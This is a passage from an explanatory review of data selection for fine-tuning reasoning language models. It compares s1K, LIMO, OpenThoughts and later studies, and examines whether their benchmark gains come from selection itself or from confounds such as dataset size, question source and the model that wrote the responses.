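*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the LIMA idea to reasoning data, in which each response includes a long trace of intermediate steps before the answer. It collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths and science, and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model to write a trace and an answer for each.

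They then reduced the pool in three steps:

1. **Quality.** They removed examples with errors or formatting problems, and set aside 384 from datasets they trusted.
2. **Difficulty.** They dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, which left 24,496.
3. **Diversity.** They had a language model label each question by field, drew a field at random, and then drew a question from it, favouring those with longer traces. They repeated this until they had 1,000.

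People chose the sources for s1K, but nearly all the later choices followed automatic rules. A language model graded the answers in the final set and marked only 53.6% of them correct. The researchers accepted the wrong answers because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

*s1: Simple test-time scaling* compared s1K with other selections from the same pool by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each. It tested the resulting models on AIME, a hard American school maths contest; MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions.

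| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over fields | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

A set of the 1,000 longest traces did better than s1K on GPQA (59.6) but worse on MATH500 (90.4) and AIME.

s1K's lead over random selection looks large on AIME, but the 2024 contest has only 30 problems, so the gap is four problems. On GPQA, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.6 points in s1K's favour to 2.5 in favour of the random sample. These intervals don't cover the luck of the random draw itself, and the table has only one random set. In Xia's experiments, five random samples differed by several points on a single test.

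### LIMO: harder problems, better solutions

*LIMO* (2025) began with tens of millions of maths problems and kept 817. Ye, Huang and colleagues removed problems that a small maths model could solve, then those that strong reasoning models solved too often, and balanced the rest by topic. They collected correct solutions from people and several models, studied them to work out what made a good one, and chose among them using rules and a language model. They favoured solutions that explain the crucial steps at length and check intermediate results often.

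Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 72.8 over ten tests after training on the 817 examples. Training on OpenThoughts-114k, an earlier dataset with 114,000 examples, gave 58.3. Training on 100,000 random examples from NuminaMath, a collection of maths problems, gave 32.3, well below the 49.9 the model scored before any of this training. Ye and colleagues take this as proof that careful selection matters more than quantity. But the sets came from different sources, and different authors and models wrote the solutions, so selection is only one possible cause. The paper does not include a comparison with 817 examples picked at random from the same candidates.

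Two experiments with 500 examples each are more informative. One kept the problems the same and varied the quality of the solutions over five levels. The best solutions beat the worst by about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH500, but the worst were little more than lists of steps, so length varied along with quality. The other experiment changed only the problems, and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote all the solutions. Training on past AIME problems gave 91.2% on MATH500 and 51.5% on the 2024 AIME, where it beat training on easier problems by 16 points.

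Those AIME problems were drawn at random from past contests. The model trained on the full LIMO set scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH500. A smaller random sample from a hard source, with solutions from a strong model, therefore produced a model that scored within two AIME problems of the one trained on the curated set.

The base model mattered far more. Trained on the same 817 examples, the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat scored 10.0% on AIME.

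### OpenThoughts: 31,600 examples at every step

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. Each experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. In the experiments on choosing questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the responses. The researchers averaged scores over eight maths, coding and science tests.

The source of the questions had the largest effect. Training on the best of 27 coding sources gave an average score of 38.8, and training on the worst gave 21.6. Human-written questions had no clear advantage. Training on maths questions written by a language model gave 58.8 on the maths tests, compared with 58.5 for human-written ones. Mixing the two best coding sources gave 41.3, but mixing the best 16 gave 36.4, so adding weaker sources for variety lowered the score.

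Choosing questions within a source also helped. The best rule for coding had a small language model rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. The best rule for maths and science had a model answer each question and kept the questions with the longest answers. The paper reports gains over random selection of about 4 points in maths and 6 in coding, with standard errors of about half a point. Filters based on embeddings did worse. The researchers used the same eight tests to choose the best rules and to measure the gains, so the gains may be somewhat inflated.

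Choosing among answers was much less useful. For maths, the researchers generated 63,200 answers and kept half by various rules. Random selection averaged 41.6, compared with 41.1 for keeping the shortest answers and 40.0 for checking the answers with a GPT model.

### Which comparisons hold size, source and response model fixed?

| Comparison | Size | Source | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
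| LIMA and Alpaca | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| LIMA and DEITA | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Tülu mixtures, random samples and RDS+ | Same | Same pool | Depends on the examples chosen |
| s1K and other sets of 1,000 | Same | Same pool | Same model |
| LIMO and the two larger sets | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| LIMO, 500 solutions of varying quality | Same | Same problems | Differs |
| LIMO, 500 problems of varying difficulty | Same | Differs | Same model |
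| OpenThoughts, filtered and random questions | Same | Same | Same model |

The model that writes the responses can matter as much as the selection. When Guha and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, the average rose by 1.9 points for coding data and 2.6 for maths data. With Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the coding data averaged 29.0 instead of 44.2. They also report that OpenThoughts data beat LIMO and a later version of s1K across dataset sizes, but the sources and response models differed, so the result doesn't show the effect of example choice alone.

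The two tests that hold all three factors constant, from s1 and OpenThoughts, favour selecting hard questions or questions with long answers. But like Xia's test of long examples, they match the sets by number of examples, not by number of tokens. Neither test compares an automatic score with experts who picked examples one by one.

### Tests from late 2025 and 2026

Later results on difficulty and length are mixed. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers reasoning about images and text, filtering by difficulty and removing very short examples both lowered performance. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers and kept all 583,000 examples. The filtered sets were also smaller, so the comparison was not at equal size.

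*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) compares sets of 4,000 traces from the second version of LIMO and reports that longer traces trained better models. Four models wrote the traces, and some may write longer traces than others, so selecting the longest could also mean favoring one model's traces.

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) measures a response's difficulty by the probability that the model being trained assigns to it, much as perplexity selection does. It argues that the best difficulty rule depends on the model's capacity.

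The cleanest of these tests found that selection made almost no difference. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored 62,562 reasoning examples by the structure of their traces, trained on the top 15,607, and then repeated the training with the same number of random examples from the same pool. The selected set scored 69.5, the random set 69.0 and the whole pool 69.5. The paper had predicted that selection would win by more than 2 points. Earlier versions of the data had seemed to show that smaller sets worked better, but those subsets came from different collections, and the pattern disappeared in the comparison with a random sample.
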